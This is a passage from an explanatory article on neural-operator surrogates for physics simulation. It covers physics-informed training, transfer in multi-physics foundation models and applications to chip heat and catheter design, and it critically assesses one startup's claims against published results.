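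Public collections save some of this work. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* describes one called the Well, which has 15 terabytes of data on 19 kinds of fluid behaviour, from sound waves to merging neutron stars. But a single sample with a trillion values, the largest size Accelerated Understanding reportedly trained on, takes up four terabytes, so the whole collection is smaller than four such samples. At that size, the company probably either generated its own examples or relied on the equations.

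Measurements are even scarcer. Weather forecasters have decades of satellite observations, but in most fields someone has to build an experiment first, which is expensive. In *RealPDEBench*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) say this expense is why most physics models are trained on simulated data and tested only on simulated data.

### From easy problems to hard ones

According to Summify, Accelerated Understanding trains its model on a curriculum that starts with simpler equations and lower resolutions.

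Starting on coarse grids saves a lot of computation. Anandkumar describes an earlier project in which her team trained a neural operator on coarse solver data, then adjusted it using a few fine-grid simulations and the equations.

Ma and colleagues found that models often do not learn simple physics from complicated physics, which is a reason to include simpler equations in training. The published models they tested had errors of 1% to 6% on a full fluid equation, but 13% to 31% on a simplified version without pressure or viscosity.

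They then used half of their simulation budget on the simplified equation, which took about 24 times less computation to solve. The error on the full equation fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. For a fluid five times more viscous than any in the training data, it fell from 8.3% to 2.2%. The benefit was much smaller for an equation that describes flame fronts, where the error fell only from 0.37% to 0.34%. All these experiments trained the model on both kinds of data together, so the results support including simple physics but provide little evidence about whether it should come first.

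*Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) mixed simulations of fluid flowing past no obstacle, one obstacle or several. Adding easy cases to a few hard ones recovered much of the accuracy of training on hard cases alone, but with a large enough budget, using only hard cases gave the lowest error. Few companies could afford a budget that large at a trillion points per sample.

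### Learning from the equation

A program can check whether a prediction satisfies the governing equation without knowing the right answer. For the heat equation, a prediction û has the PDE residual

r = ∂û/∂t − ν ∂²û/∂x²

which is zero everywhere if the prediction is correct. The training procedure then minimises

loss = data error + λ × mean of r² + boundary error + initial error

The data error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the solver's solution. The boundary error measures how far the prediction is from the conditions at the edges, such as a rod's ends staying at zero degrees, and the initial error does the same for the starting state. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the equation counts relative to the data.

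Take the heated ring again, with ν = 0.1 and a starting state of sin x. The correct solution is exp(−0.1t) sin x. Suppose the model predicts exp(−0.2t) sin x instead. This prediction changes at a rate of −0.2 exp(−0.2t) sin x, but heat flow accounts for only half of that. The residual is the other half:

r = −0.1 exp(−0.2t) sin x

The residual r is negative where the ring is warmer than average, because the predicted temperature falls too fast there, and positive where the ring is colder than average, because the temperature rises too fast. At nearly every point, then, the residual shows that the decay is too fast. If the model's decay rate is c, the mean squared residual at the start is ½(c − 0.1)², so training can reduce it by moving c from 0.2 towards 0.1, without a solver first working out the correct solution.

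The initial error is essential here because a prediction of zero degrees everywhere satisfies the heat equation perfectly, and so does one that starts at 5 sin x and decays at the right rate.

To calculate r, the program needs derivatives of the model's output. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives three ways to get them. Finite differences compare neighbouring grid values, as the solver's rule for the rod does, and are fast but inaccurate on coarse grids. Automatic differentiation, which training software already uses to adjust weights, is exact but slow and needs a lot of memory. The third method uses the waves inside a Fourier layer. The derivative of e^(ikx) is the same wave multiplied by ik, so the program multiplies each coefficient by ik, transforms back and applies the chain rule to the projection network.

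The Fourier method is exact and fast on an even grid, but like the FNO, it has difficulty with functions that do not repeat. It also requires far more communication than finite differences when the grid is spread over thousands of processors.

### From one case to a family of cases

The older way to use the residual is a physics-informed neural network, or PINN. It takes a position and a time and returns the temperature there, but it is trained for a single starting state, so the user has to train it again for a different one. Anandkumar writes that training often fails on practical problems that change over time, and that even when training succeeds, PINNs are typically no faster than solvers.

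A physics-informed neural operator, or PINO, learns a family of cases. The developer draws many starting states at random and trains one neural operator to predict the solution for all of them, so solving a new case takes a single run. Only some of the starting states need a solver's solution, and the program can calculate the residual on a finer grid than the data. For more accuracy, a user can continue training on the equation for one case. According to Summify's summary, Accelerated Understanding uses PINNs, but the summary describes one model for many cases, which fits a PINO better.

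Li and colleagues, including Anandkumar, introduced the physics-informed neural operator (PINO) in 2021. They trained Fourier neural operators (FNOs) on coarse data, with and without a penalty for the equation's residual on a finer grid, and tested them on three grids. For Burgers' equation, for example, the data had 32 points in space and 25 in time, and they computed the residual at 128 points in space and 100 in time.

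| Problem | Training | Error on the data's grid | Error on a finer grid | Error on the finest grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | Data only | 0.32% | 3.32% | 3.76% |
| Burgers' equation | Data and equation | 0.17% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Darcy flow | Data only | 5.41% | 9.01% | 9.46% |
| Darcy flow | Data and equation | 5.23% | 1.56% | 1.58% |
| Kolmogorov flow | Data only | 8.28% | 8.27% | 8.30% |
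| Kolmogorov flow | Data and equation | 6.04% | 6.02% | 6.01% |

For Burgers' equation and Darcy flow, the residual removed most of the extra error on finer grids. Kolmogorov flow had no extra error on finer grids, but the residual reduced the error by about a quarter on every grid. In her 2024 slides, Anandkumar said that a PINO "perfectly learns physical effects at all scales", with an example that went from a 64 × 64 grid to 256 × 256. "Perfectly" is too strong for an error of 6%. In the 2021 paper, the close match at fine scales came after further training on each test case.

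That extra training can give very accurate results, but it takes time. On a longer Kolmogorov flow, it brought the error down to 0.9% in about eight minutes per case, while a PINN took 76 minutes and still had an error of 18.7%. The PINO took ten minutes from scratch, so starting from a trained operator saved only about two. An engineer who spent eight minutes on each of thousands of designs would lose much of the speed that makes a surrogate useful.

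The PINO also worked on some problems without any solver data. For the shorter Kolmogorov flow, its error was 6.2% with no solver solutions, 6.0% with 800 and 5.0% with 2,200.

Later results are mixed. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that adding the equation made their FNOs less accurate. Other researchers have changed how the model uses the physics. *A Physics-informed Multi-resolution Neural Operator* (2025) addresses a common requirement in earlier designs that every input be sampled at the same closely spaced points. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) trains networks to represent the non-linear terms in an equation instead of its whole solution, and reports more reliable predictions outside the training range.

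### Can a model surpass its training data?

The founders argue that the equations let their model improve itself. It can predict outcomes for new starting states, measure the residuals and adjust its weights, all without new solver runs. According to Summify, they say this feedback is dense, unlike the sparse human ratings that help train language models, and takes the model beyond the quality of its original data. Anandkumar is more cautious in her essay, where she writes that a PINO "can potentially surpass" the accuracy of its training data.

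The residual gives denser feedback than a person rating a chatbot's answer, with a number at every grid point instead of one judgement on the whole text. But those numbers largely repeat the same information. On the ring, a thousand points all showed that one decay rate was too high. The comparison with chatbot ratings also leaves out most of a language model's training, in which every token provides an error signal.

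The Darcy experiment is good evidence for the claim because the data alone could not have supplied the detail in the PINO's predictions. The data were on an 11 × 11 grid, which is too coarse to capture the flow, yet the PINO had an error of 1.6% on a 61 × 61 grid.

A model can also outperform the solver whose output it was trained on, even when the equation isn't used in training. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) prove this for a wave that moves at constant speed. A coarse solver flattens such waves, especially short ones. They fitted a model with only two adjustable numbers to the solver's output at one wavelength. At some shorter wavelengths, the model was closer to the true solution than the solver was, because it was too simple to copy the solver's full pattern of errors. Larger networks, including FNOs, sometimes showed the same effect on Burgers' equation.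 Koehler and Thuerey stress that the effect depends on the equation, the solver and the network. If Accelerated Understanding's model does beat its solvers, training on the equations may be only part of the reason.

Self-improvement is also limited by how accurately the program can calculate the derivatives it uses to check the equation. Li and colleagues minimised the residual for Kolmogorov flow without solver data, using finite differences in time. With time steps of 1/16, the error stayed above 31% however fine the spatial grid was, because the model had learned to satisfy a crude version of the equation. With steps eight times shorter and the finest spatial grid, the error was 0.34%.

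The remedy is a finer grid, which is also how engineers make a solver more accurate. Residual training therefore still requires the extra computation of high resolution, but during training instead of every time the model is used.

### When the residual is a poor guide

Even with exact derivatives, the residual can be a misleading measure of error. Adding a constant ripple of 0.001 sin 100x to the correct solution for the ring changes no temperature by more than a thousandth of a degree, but taking the second derivative multiplies the ripple by 10,000, so the residual reaches 1. The guess that decayed twice as fast as the correct solution had a residual of at most 0.1. Squaring the residuals therefore makes the harmless ripple count a hundred times more than the wrong decay rate, which is the error an engineer would care about.

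Imbalances like this make the loss hard to minimise. Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre, reports that PINNs can fail because training can't find the solution, even though the network can represent it. It suggests, among other remedies, another kind of curriculum, which starts with an easy version of the equation and gradually makes it harder. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) covers better optimisers and seven schemes for balancing the terms in the loss, a number that suggests none of the schemes works everywhere.

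Long periods cause a different problem, because a prediction can match the starting state, drop quickly to zero and then satisfy the heat equation for the rest of the time. It violates the equation only during the drop, so training provides little information about what should happen later. One remedy, also in the lecture notes, is to give later times less weight until the predictions for earlier times are right.

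Solver data helps more directly. When Li and colleagues trained a PINN and a PINO to predict a fluid's motion over 50 time units without solver data, both had errors above 50%. Adding 4,800 solver examples reduced the PINO's error to 2.87%. An FNO trained on data alone reached 3.04%, so nearly all the improvement came from the data. Further training on individual cases then reduced the PINO's error to 1.84%.

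A small residual does not guarantee a small error either. Suppose the residual is 0.001 everywhere on the ring. It acts like a weak heater, and after 100 time units the predicted temperature is 0.1 degrees too high. If the residual is instead 0.001 sin 10x, heat flows from the slightly warmed stretches to the slightly cooled ones, and the error never exceeds 0.0001 degrees.

For the heat equation, a developer can calculate a limit on the error, which is never larger than the initial error plus the largest residual multiplied by the elapsed time. In a chaotic flow, small errors grow exponentially, so a similar limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. The developer then needs to compare the model's output with a trusted solution or a measurement.

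### When the equation is wrong

So far we have assumed the equation is correct, but engineers often work with approximate ones, as in large eddy simulation. A model trained on an approximate equation learns that equation's errors. Suppose the ring's true ν is 0.12 but the developer enters 0.1. A perfectly trained model would then predict a wave height of 0.905 at t = 1, while a thermometer would show 0.887. The residual would be zero, so more training on the equation would not correct the error.

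Anandkumar replies that neural operators can also learn from observations. She says FourCastNet is more accurate than conventional forecasts because its training data, which included satellite measurements, let it overcome errors in the forecasters' equations. Learning from observations works where measurements are plentiful.

If the form of the equation is known and only a material property is missing, a model can sometimes infer that property from the equation's solution. Li and colleagues trained a model to use the pattern of Darcy flow to identify which of two materials lay at each point, and it was right 97% of the time. But this test used simulated flows that obeyed the assumed equation exactly. If the equation lacks a term, adjusting its constants may only hide the omission.

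### The gap between simulation and reality

Even a simulation with the right equations can differ from a real machine. Hu and colleagues built experiments and matching simulations for five systems, four with water flowing past an object and one with a flame. In the water experiments, they added glass beads a hundredth of a millimetre wide, lit them with a sheet of laser light and filmed them to measure the flow. The incoming water was never perfectly uniform, and the cameras added noise. The simulations had numerical errors and simplified physics, but they could provide quantities that the cameras couldn't measure.

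The researchers trained models on simulations, on measurements, or on simulations followed by measurements, and tested them all on measurements. The simulated and real data differed significantly, but models that started with simulations were consistently more accurate and learned faster than those trained on measurements alone. This supports the usual practice of doing most of the training on simulations and then adjusting the model with a few experiments.

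Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *PhysGuard* that adjusting a simulation-trained model on a small set of measurements can damage what it learned about physics. Their method limits how much the weights most important to that knowledge can change, and it did better than the alternatives on most measures in Hu and colleagues' benchmark. *Beyond Simulation* (2026) addresses the same problem by correcting the model's output.

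Summify says that building in the laws of physics addresses this gap for Accelerated Understanding. Doing so can reduce the part of the gap caused by a solver's coarse grid. But the solver and the residual normally use the same equation and description of the machine. If water enters unevenly, or a chip has a poor thermal joint, and the model omits this, both will lead to the same wrong answer. Anandkumar told Business Standard that the company's AI replaces expensive experiments, but her team still 3D-printed its catheter design and tested it at the end.

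## One model for many kinds of physics

Accelerated Understanding is betting that one large model trained on many fields will outperform a specialist model in each of them, although a company could also use all the methods described so far to build a model that only simulates heat in chips. According to Summify's summary of their interview, the founders took the idea from OpenAI, whose GPT models handle many language tasks that once needed separate programs. They chose semiconductors, energy and aerospace as test areas because the three seem so different. One model trained on all three reportedly did better than models of the same size trained on only one.

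The summary includes no scores, and the meaning of the result depends on how much data each model had. Suppose each specialist trained on 10,000 simulations from its own field, and the general model trained on all 30,000. If the general model predicts chips better than the chip specialist, the simulations of turbines and wings have helped it with chips, which researchers call transfer. But a chip maker would also want to know whether another 20,000 chip simulations would have helped more, which this comparison does not test.

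Because all the models were the same size, the general one can't have won only by being bigger. But the large size may have hurt the specialists, since a very large network trained on a narrow set of examples can fit their quirks instead of the underlying pattern. Smaller specialists might have performed better.

### What a trillion parameters means here

According to the summary, the company's largest model has a trillion parameters. Anandkumar had earlier told Shaastra, a science magazine from the Indian university IIT Madras, that her team had built a model about the size of GPT-2 that could solve several kinds of PDE, including those for fluids and heat. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion parameters, so the new model would be more than 600 times larger.

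Parameter counts are hard to compare between neural operators and language models. A standard language model uses nearly every parameter to process each token. If a neural operator applied a trillion parameters to each of five trillion points this way, one prediction would require about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take 64 days at the speed ORBIT-2 reached on its supercomputer.

The weights R_k in a Fourier layer act once per wave, so adding more of them takes far less computation than adding weights that act at every point. A plain FNO with four layers, 256 channels and 44 modes along each of four axes has about a trillion of them (4 × 256² × 44⁴). Unless the company used a smaller model for the five-trillion-point test, most of the model's parameters probably each act on only a small part of the data, as these weights do.

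A trillion parameters is therefore weak evidence of how much physics the model has learned. Measurements of the model's error at several sizes would be more informative, but neither Dastin nor Business Standard reports them.

### Feeding different physics into one network

A chip simulation might contain temperature and voltage, while a wing simulation contains pressure, density and velocity. One network can accept both if it has a separate set of lifting weights, a learned list of numbers, for each quantity. At every point, the network multiplies each quantity by its weights and adds up the results. A missing quantity adds nothing, and the later layers are the same for every problem. Polymathic AI, a research collaboration, trained its fluid model Walrus on 63 quantities.

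Walrus also combines two- and three-dimensional data. According to *How Liquids and Gases Behave*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Walrus treats a two-dimensional simulation as a volume one point deep. Separate encoders convert the two kinds of data into a common form for the model's middle layers. The training data included about eight million two-dimensional examples and four million three-dimensional ones.

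Telling the network which laws apply is harder. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* that the same starting state can develop very differently under different laws. On the heated ring, sin x shrinks to 0.905 of its height by t = 1 if ν is 0.1, but to 0.819 if ν is 0.2. A developer can supply ν as an extra input channel with the same value at every point, and can encode the choice of equation similarly. But a full description must also include the boundaries, the materials and the physical scale, and Wiesner and colleagues argue that supplying all of this becomes impractical as the variety of problems grows.

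They use in-context learning instead. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and a physics model can infer the law from a few earlier states in the same way. If the wave on the ring had a height of 1 at one moment and 0.905 at the next, the model can predict that the height will be 0.819 after another interval of the same length. It doesn't need ν or the length of the interval to do this, as long as the intervals are equal.

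The earlier states may not be enough to identify the law, though. A ring that loses heat evenly to the surrounding air could also go from 1 to 0.905 and then to 0.819. The two laws would give different predictions only if something new happened, such as a small heater adding a wave with k = 3. Under the heat equation, that wave would shrink to 0.407 of its height in one interval, but with even cooling it would shrink only to 0.905. A prompt containing only sin x would not give a model enough information to choose between these predictions.

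In-context learning is also awkward for design work, because an engineer planning a new chip has no earlier states to put in the prompt. The engineer would have to generate the first few states with a solver or use a model that accepts a description of the materials and layout. In their published remarks, the founders do not explain how a customer specifies the physics of a query to Accelerated Understanding's model.

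### Public models from 2024 to 2026

MPP, Poseidon and DPOT, all published in 2024, set the pattern for training one model on many kinds of physics. Anandkumar co-wrote the DPOT paper. All three models are based on the Transformer and predict the next state of a system from one or more earlier ones. Wiesner and colleagues write that such general models were more accurate than models trained on a single kind of physics. But developers still fine-tuned the general models for unfamiliar tasks by training them further on examples of each new task.

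Wiesner and colleagues built the General Physics Transformer (GPhyT) to work without fine-tuning. They trained it on 1.8 terabytes of data from seven kinds of two-dimensional fluid simulation, including shock waves in gas, fluid heated from below, flow around obstacles and two fluids moving through a porous material. GPhyT takes in four successive states and estimates how fast each quantity is changing. A conventional time-stepping rule then calculates the next state. During training, they varied the time between states and rescaled each dataset separately, so that the model had to infer the speed and size of a process from the four input states.

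They trained MPP, Poseidon, DPOT and a U-Net in the same way for comparison. When predicting one step ahead, GPhyT's median squared error was one seventh that of DPOT, the best of the other general physics models. Because these errors are squared, GPhyT's typical error was about 2.6 times smaller. The U-Net, which was not designed for physics, beat both MPP and Poseidon. Over 24 steps, Poseidon slightly overtook GPhyT. The researchers say that none of the models could replace a numerical solver, and that accuracy and stability would have to improve by orders of magnitude for practical engineering.

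They also tested the models, without fine-tuning, on physics absent from the training data. Some tests changed only the boundary conditions. Two used new systems: supersonic flow around an obstacle, and a turbulent layer of hot and cold gas that loses heat by radiation. From the first step, GPhyT's errors were considerably higher on these two systems than on familiar ones. Across all the unfamiliar tests, GPhyT was the only model whose median error stayed below 1 for the whole rollout. This is a low bar, because predicting the average value everywhere would give an error of 1.

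The supersonic test also combined familiar elements, because the training data had included both shock waves and obstacles. The test fits Anandkumar's comparison of physical systems to words that combine into sentences, but it is weaker evidence that a model can handle physics unlike any in its training data.

Walrus, released in late 2025, has 1.3 billion parameters and covers 19 kinds of fluid behaviour. After training, its developers fine-tuned it on another 500,000 examples, partly from three additional fluid datasets. When predicting one step ahead, it had a lower error than MPP, Poseidon and DPOT on 18 of the 19 kinds, and its error was on average 63.6% lower than the best competitor's. Over 20 to 60 steps, it was the most accurate on 12.

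Part of the improvement in long forecasts came from shifting the data randomly. In a Transformer that divides its input into patches, aliasing errors build up at the same positions at every step. Walrus spreads these errors out by shifting the data a random distance before each step and shifting the result back afterwards. This reduced long-term error in 89% of the scenarios.

These scores all compare Walrus with other general models, so they do not separate the effect of training on many fields from the effects of Walrus's size and design. Measuring transfer requires comparing the same network with and without training on other physics.

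### What different equations share

Some transfer between kinds of physics is reasonable to expect. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) argues that many phenomena share mathematical building blocks, such as diffusion, in which a quantity spreads out, and advection, in which a flow carries it along. Michael McCabe, the lead developer of Walrus, made a practical version of this argument when he told the Simons Foundation that physics new to one group of researchers "might be something another field has been handling for a while."

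According to Summify, the principles shared by Accelerated Understanding's test areas include conservation of energy, causality and object permanence. Of these, conservation has the clearest mathematical form. Let u be the amount of some conserved quantity per unit of length, and let J be the rate at which it flows past a point. Then

∂u/∂t = −∂J/∂x

This means that the amount at a place changes only by what flows in minus what flows out. Heat, mass and electric charge all obey an equation of this form. For heat in a uniform rod, J = −α ∂u/∂x, which gives the heat equation. For Burgers' equation, J = ½u² − ν ∂u/∂x. A model trained on both could learn that whatever leaves one place enters the neighboring place, without having to learn it separately for each equation.

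But conservation does not determine J, and J makes heat behave differently from a moving fluid. On the ring, conservation fixes only one weight in the Fourier layer, R_0, which must be 1 to keep the average temperature constant. The weights for all the other waves could still be anything. Causality, the principle that later events cannot affect earlier ones, also applies to every process, so it provides little information about any particular one.

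Semiconductors, energy and aerospace are industries, not kinds of physics, so they may also have more in common than they seem to. Heat spreads through a chip, hot rock and a spacecraft's heat shield according to the same equation with different constants. A model could therefore benefit from training on all three industries even if, say, training on fluids didn't help it with electromagnetic waves. Ma and colleagues' experiment, in which a simplified fluid equation helped a model learn the full one, also involved closely related equations.

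### When other physics does not help

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly in five model designs (DPOT, GPhyT, MPP, Poseidon and MORPH), using new data they generated for eight PDEs. For each design and equation, they compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned on the new data, with a network of the same design and size trained from scratch. Pretraining made the predictions worse in 15 of the 40 comparisons. On average, it increased the error by 2.3%.

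That average depends heavily on one result. Pretraining almost tripled Poseidon's error on the Fisher–KPP equation, which can describe how a population spreads. This was the easiest equation for most of the models, with a median error of about 1% under familiar conditions, so a threefold increase may matter little in practice. Without this result, pretraining would have reduced the error by about 2.7% on average. Some gains were substantial, such as a 38% reduction in Poseidon's error on a test case called Decay. Even so, the results offer little evidence that pretraining reliably helps with new problems.

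Larger models tended to be more accurate, but not consistently. The largest of the three pretrained sizes was the most accurate in 23 of the 40 cases, and the error fell with each increase in size in only 18. All three are far smaller than a trillion-parameter model, so the founders could still be right that transfer becomes dependable at a much larger scale, but these results show no clear trend towards it.

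The models were also less accurate when the time between states was shorter or longer than in training. The error was on average almost five times higher than under familiar conditions, though the median increase was only about twofold. For the wave equation, the error was about nine times higher. Each equation is the same for any time step, so the models had partly learned patterns tied to the intervals in their training data.

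*When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) describes a clearer failure. In one test, a model pretrained on related equations and fine-tuned on a new one had an error of 0.186, about twice the 0.094 of a model trained from scratch. Tripling the fine-tuning made no difference.

According to *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), extra physics can do harm because different equations can require incompatible values for the same weights, so learning one can overwrite another. For example, by t = 1, the heat equation multiplies the ring's k = 3 wave by 0.407. If the ring instead vibrates like a string, starting from rest and with a wave speed of 1, the factor is cos 3, or about −0.99, which turns the wave upside down. A single Fourier layer trained equally on both would learn a factor of about −0.29, which is wrong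 for both. A larger network can learn to tell the two cases apart, but this uses some of its capacity.

The paper's remedy is a sparse mixture of experts, a design already common in language models. The network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each input to only a few of them. The model can then use different weights for heat and vibration. Such a model could have a trillion parameters but use only a small fraction of them for any one query. But the more completely the router separates the kinds of physics, the more the model resembles a collection of separate specialist models.

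Transfer also occurs where shared laws can hardly explain it. *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (2026) lists cases in which models pretrained on particle collisions outperformed models trained from scratch on cosmology, flood forecasting and even the activity of nerve cells, when data in those fields were limited. Researchers do not yet know why. Conservation of energy is unlikely to explain better predictions of nerve activity, so pretraining may simply have given the networks useful starting weights. The relevance of the pretraining data can still matter a great deal. In medical imaging, according to the same paper, pretraining on about two million ultrasound images worked better than on more than 140 million ordinary images.

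Accelerated Understanding's general model could beat its specialist models for reasons other than having learned universal laws. The company could test this by replacing the energy simulations in its training data with an equal amount of unrelated data. If the chip predictions stayed just as good, the improvement would have come from the extra training and not from the physics of energy systems.

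### How many examples a field needs

Some of Anandkumar's own results suggest that a model for a single field may need little data. In fusion, according to Latent Space, a few thousand samples are enough to predict disruptions, in which a reactor suddenly loses control of its plasma. FourCastNet, trained on fifty thousand samples, predicted some hurricanes well although its training data contained few hurricanes. In her essay, Anandkumar suggests that hurricanes may be easy to learn because they have a distinctive physical signature, warm ocean air rising into the storm.

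These counts understate the size of the datasets. Each sample for the original FourCastNet was a map of the whole Earth with about a million points and 20 quantities at each. Fifty thousand such maps contain roughly a trillion values, though many are redundant.

Still, within one field, such results weaken the case for a giant model. If a few thousand samples are enough and a solver can produce them, a small specialized model takes little compute to train and run. The FNOs in the 2020 comparison of rollouts and one-pass prediction had between 0.4 and 6.6 million parameters. With the two-dimensional fluid solver that Ma and colleagues timed, a hundred GPUs could generate 3,000 examples in about a day.

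The case for a general model is stronger where even a few thousand samples are too many to produce. A solver run with a trillion points may take so much computation that a company can do only ten. If pretraining on other problems made ten runs enough, it could be very valuable, even if the model were no more accurate than a specialist trained on thousands. The Latent Space hosts describe Anandkumar's emphasis on built-in structure as a different route to scale, not a rejection of it. Results from GPhyT offer some support for building in structure, since its accuracy in long rollouts fell by nearly a factor of ten when its developers stopped supplying it with calculated rates of change in space and time.

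Customers need to know how many new simulations or measurements they would have to supply before the general model matched a specialized one. Anandkumar's 2024 plan included fine-tuning for each task, but her more recent claim that one AI can handle any physics query suggests that little or none should be necessary. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* warns that a model fine-tuned on sparse or noisy data may make predictions that are statistically likely but physically impossible. As its title suggests, the remedy is to use the governing equations during fine-tuning as well. That reduces the need for solver data, but only for customers who know which equations govern their problem.

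## Using the model to design chips and devices

A surrogate model can help an engineer predict how hot a chip will get and find ways to make it cooler. Anandkumar told Business Standard that the company's AI gives "directional feedback to see how to improve upon ideas". A neural network can give this feedback because it is differentiable, which lets a program calculate how the predicted performance would respond to a small change in any dimension or material property of the design.

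### Improving a design step by step

Let p be the list of numbers that describe a design, such as the positions of a chip's components. Let J(p) be the quantity the engineer wants to reduce, such as the peak temperature. The optimiser, which is the program that searches for a better design, applies this rule over and over:

p_new = p − η ∇J(p)

The gradient ∇J lists how fast J rises as each number in p increases, so subtracting it moves every number in the direction that lowers J. The constant η sets the size of the step. In each round, the surrogate simulates the current design, the program calculates the gradient, and the optimiser adjusts the design.

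The calculation is almost the same as in training, except that the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

As an example, take a strip of silicon of length 1, with coolers that hold both ends at zero degrees and one hot component at position y. From the formula for G given earlier, the peak temperature is at the component and equals

J(y) = y(1 − y)

so the gradient is 1 − 2y. Suppose the component starts at 0.4 and η is 0.5. The gradient is 0.2, so the first step moves the component to 0.3, and the peak falls from 0.24 to 0.21. The second step moves it to 0.1, where the peak is 0.09. The third would move it to −0.3, which is off the end of the strip.

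The optimiser therefore needs limits. In a 2023 preprint on a medical catheter, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AI-aided Geometric Design of Anti-infection Catheters*, wrote each dimension x as

x = x_min + (x_max − x_min)/(1 + e^θ)

and let the optimiser change θ instead of x. Whatever value θ takes, x stays between its limits. If a ridge must be between 20 and 30 micrometres high, θ = 0 gives 25 micrometres and θ = −5 gives 29.93.

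Some manufacturing limits do not fit this formula. For instance, following the gradient might lead to a thermal conductivity between those of aluminium and copper when the factory can use only those two metals. The engineer can either run the model once for each metal, or let the conductivity vary freely, switch to the closer metal at the end and simulate again.

Without gradients, an optimiser could change one number at a time and rerun the model, but for a design with 10,000 numbers that takes 10,001 runs per step. Automatic differentiation calculates the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as a few runs. Conventional solvers can do this too, but someone has to write a second program, called an adjoint solver, to calculate the gradient.

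Calculating the gradient takes about as much memory as training, so Accelerated Understanding may not be able to use gradient-based design at five trillion points, though it would rarely need to.

### Heat in densely packed chips

Semiconductors and energy are the company's first two markets. Dastin reported that the company believes a better grasp of physics will help engineers choose materials and control temperatures with less trial and error in a laboratory. Anandkumar told Business Standard that the work with chip makers, which she would not name, is mostly about new designs. She said that as engineers pack more transistors into less space, they have to work out how to arrange them "to make sure the physics does not come in the way." The Business Standard article gives no results from this work.

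Other groups have published results on chip heat, mostly for 3D chips, which stack several layers of circuits. Heat from a buried layer has to pass through the layers around it to get out, so moving a component in one layer can overheat another. *Self-Attention to Operator Learning-based 3D-IC Thermal Simulation* (2025) combines a Fourier neural operator with a U-Net and attention to capture fine detail better. It reports speeds more than 842 times those of commercial software, with comparable accuracy.

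*A Composable AI-Accelerated Iterative Solver for 3D-IC Thermal Modeling* (2026) divides a chip package into blocks and uses a neural operator for each one. The blocks repeatedly exchange temperatures and heat flows at their shared edges. On two test packages, the method was up to 178 times faster than Celsius, a commercial solver, with mean temperature errors of 0.068% and 0.323%. If those are percentages of absolute temperature, the larger error is about one degree for a chip at 77 °C.

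A 178-fold speed-up would cut an hour-long simulation to 20 seconds. An engineer could then try a thousand layouts in under six hours instead of six weeks.

Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) come closest to Accelerated Understanding's idea of a general model in *Therm-FM*. They started from a model pretrained on several PDEs, reasoning that heat in a chip obeys the same kind of equation as other things that spread out. They adapted it with fast, approximate simulations and a few accurate ones. For a new chip, 10 to 30 samples were enough to match or beat models trained on full datasets on several measures. A chip maker would want a general model to reduce the need for data in this way, although the pretraining that helped here was on closely related physics.

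### Lithography and other steps in chip making

To print a circuit, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The features are so small that the light spreads and blurs them, so a mask with the exact shape of the circuit would print the wrong pattern. Inverse lithography searches for a distorted mask that prints the right one. This is the same kind of problem as placing the hot component, but with an entire image to adjust.

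Anandkumar said in her 2023 slides, *AI Accelerating Science*, that traditional methods take days on hundreds or thousands of CPU clusters. A plain FNO was not an easy replacement because, according to *Generic Lithography Modeling with Dual-band Optics-Inspired Neural Networks* (2022), its repeated Fourier transforms took too much computation on images of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. *Large Scale Mask Optimization Via Convolutional Fourier Neural Operator* (2022) avoids transforms of the full image by applying one shared Fourier unit to smaller pieces. Its model also has to account for neighbouring shapes, because a change to one part of the mask affects what prints nearby.

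In her essay, Anandkumar describes a neural operator for inverse lithography, apparently this one, that produced better masks six times faster. That speed-up is far smaller than those reported for heat, but it could still cut a six-day job to one day. Research on the problem continues, and *LithoSAGE* (2026), for example, builds geometric symmetries into the network.

Besides printing, engineers simulate how each manufacturing step changes the silicon and how the finished transistor will behave. NVIDIA reports that engineers at SK hynix, a large maker of memory chips, are using its software to build their own surrogates for both kinds of simulation. Accelerated Understanding will therefore have to persuade some chip makers that its general model is better than one they can train themselves.

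The company also wants to design digital and analogue circuits together, according to Summify's machine-written summary. A digital circuit only has to distinguish high voltages from low ones, so it can tolerate some interference. An analogue circuit, such as a radio receiver, uses the exact voltage, and heat or stray electric fields from a neighbouring digital block can spoil the signal. Designers who work on the two separately must leave a safety margin between them, and a model that simulated both could show how large that margin needs to be. Any design would still have to follow the manufacturer's process design kit, a package of rules and component models for a particular production line. The summary mentions these kits but gives no example of a circuit the model has designed.

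### The catheter study

A urinary catheter is the clearest published example from Anandkumar's group of a design that was developed with a neural operator and then physically tested. *AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2024) describes it. Urine flows out of the bladder through the tube, but bacteria can swim the other way and cause an infection. Near the wall, where the flow is slowest, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of liquid turns the bacteria to face upstream.

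The researchers first simulated a coating that keeps bacteria at least three micrometres from the wall, but it made little difference. Small triangular ridges worked much better. A bacterium that follows the wall leaves it at the tip of a ridge, pointing away from its old path. The liquid also speeds up as it squeezes past the tip, which turns the bacterium back downstream.

The team described the ridges with four numbers, ran 1,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for them, and trained a Geo-FNO on the results. The Geo-FNO is a variant of the FNO that converts an irregular shape to a regular grid before applying its Fourier layers. Given the shape of a channel, it predicted how the bacteria would be distributed along the channel after 500 seconds. Its average error on 100 new shapes was about 4%.

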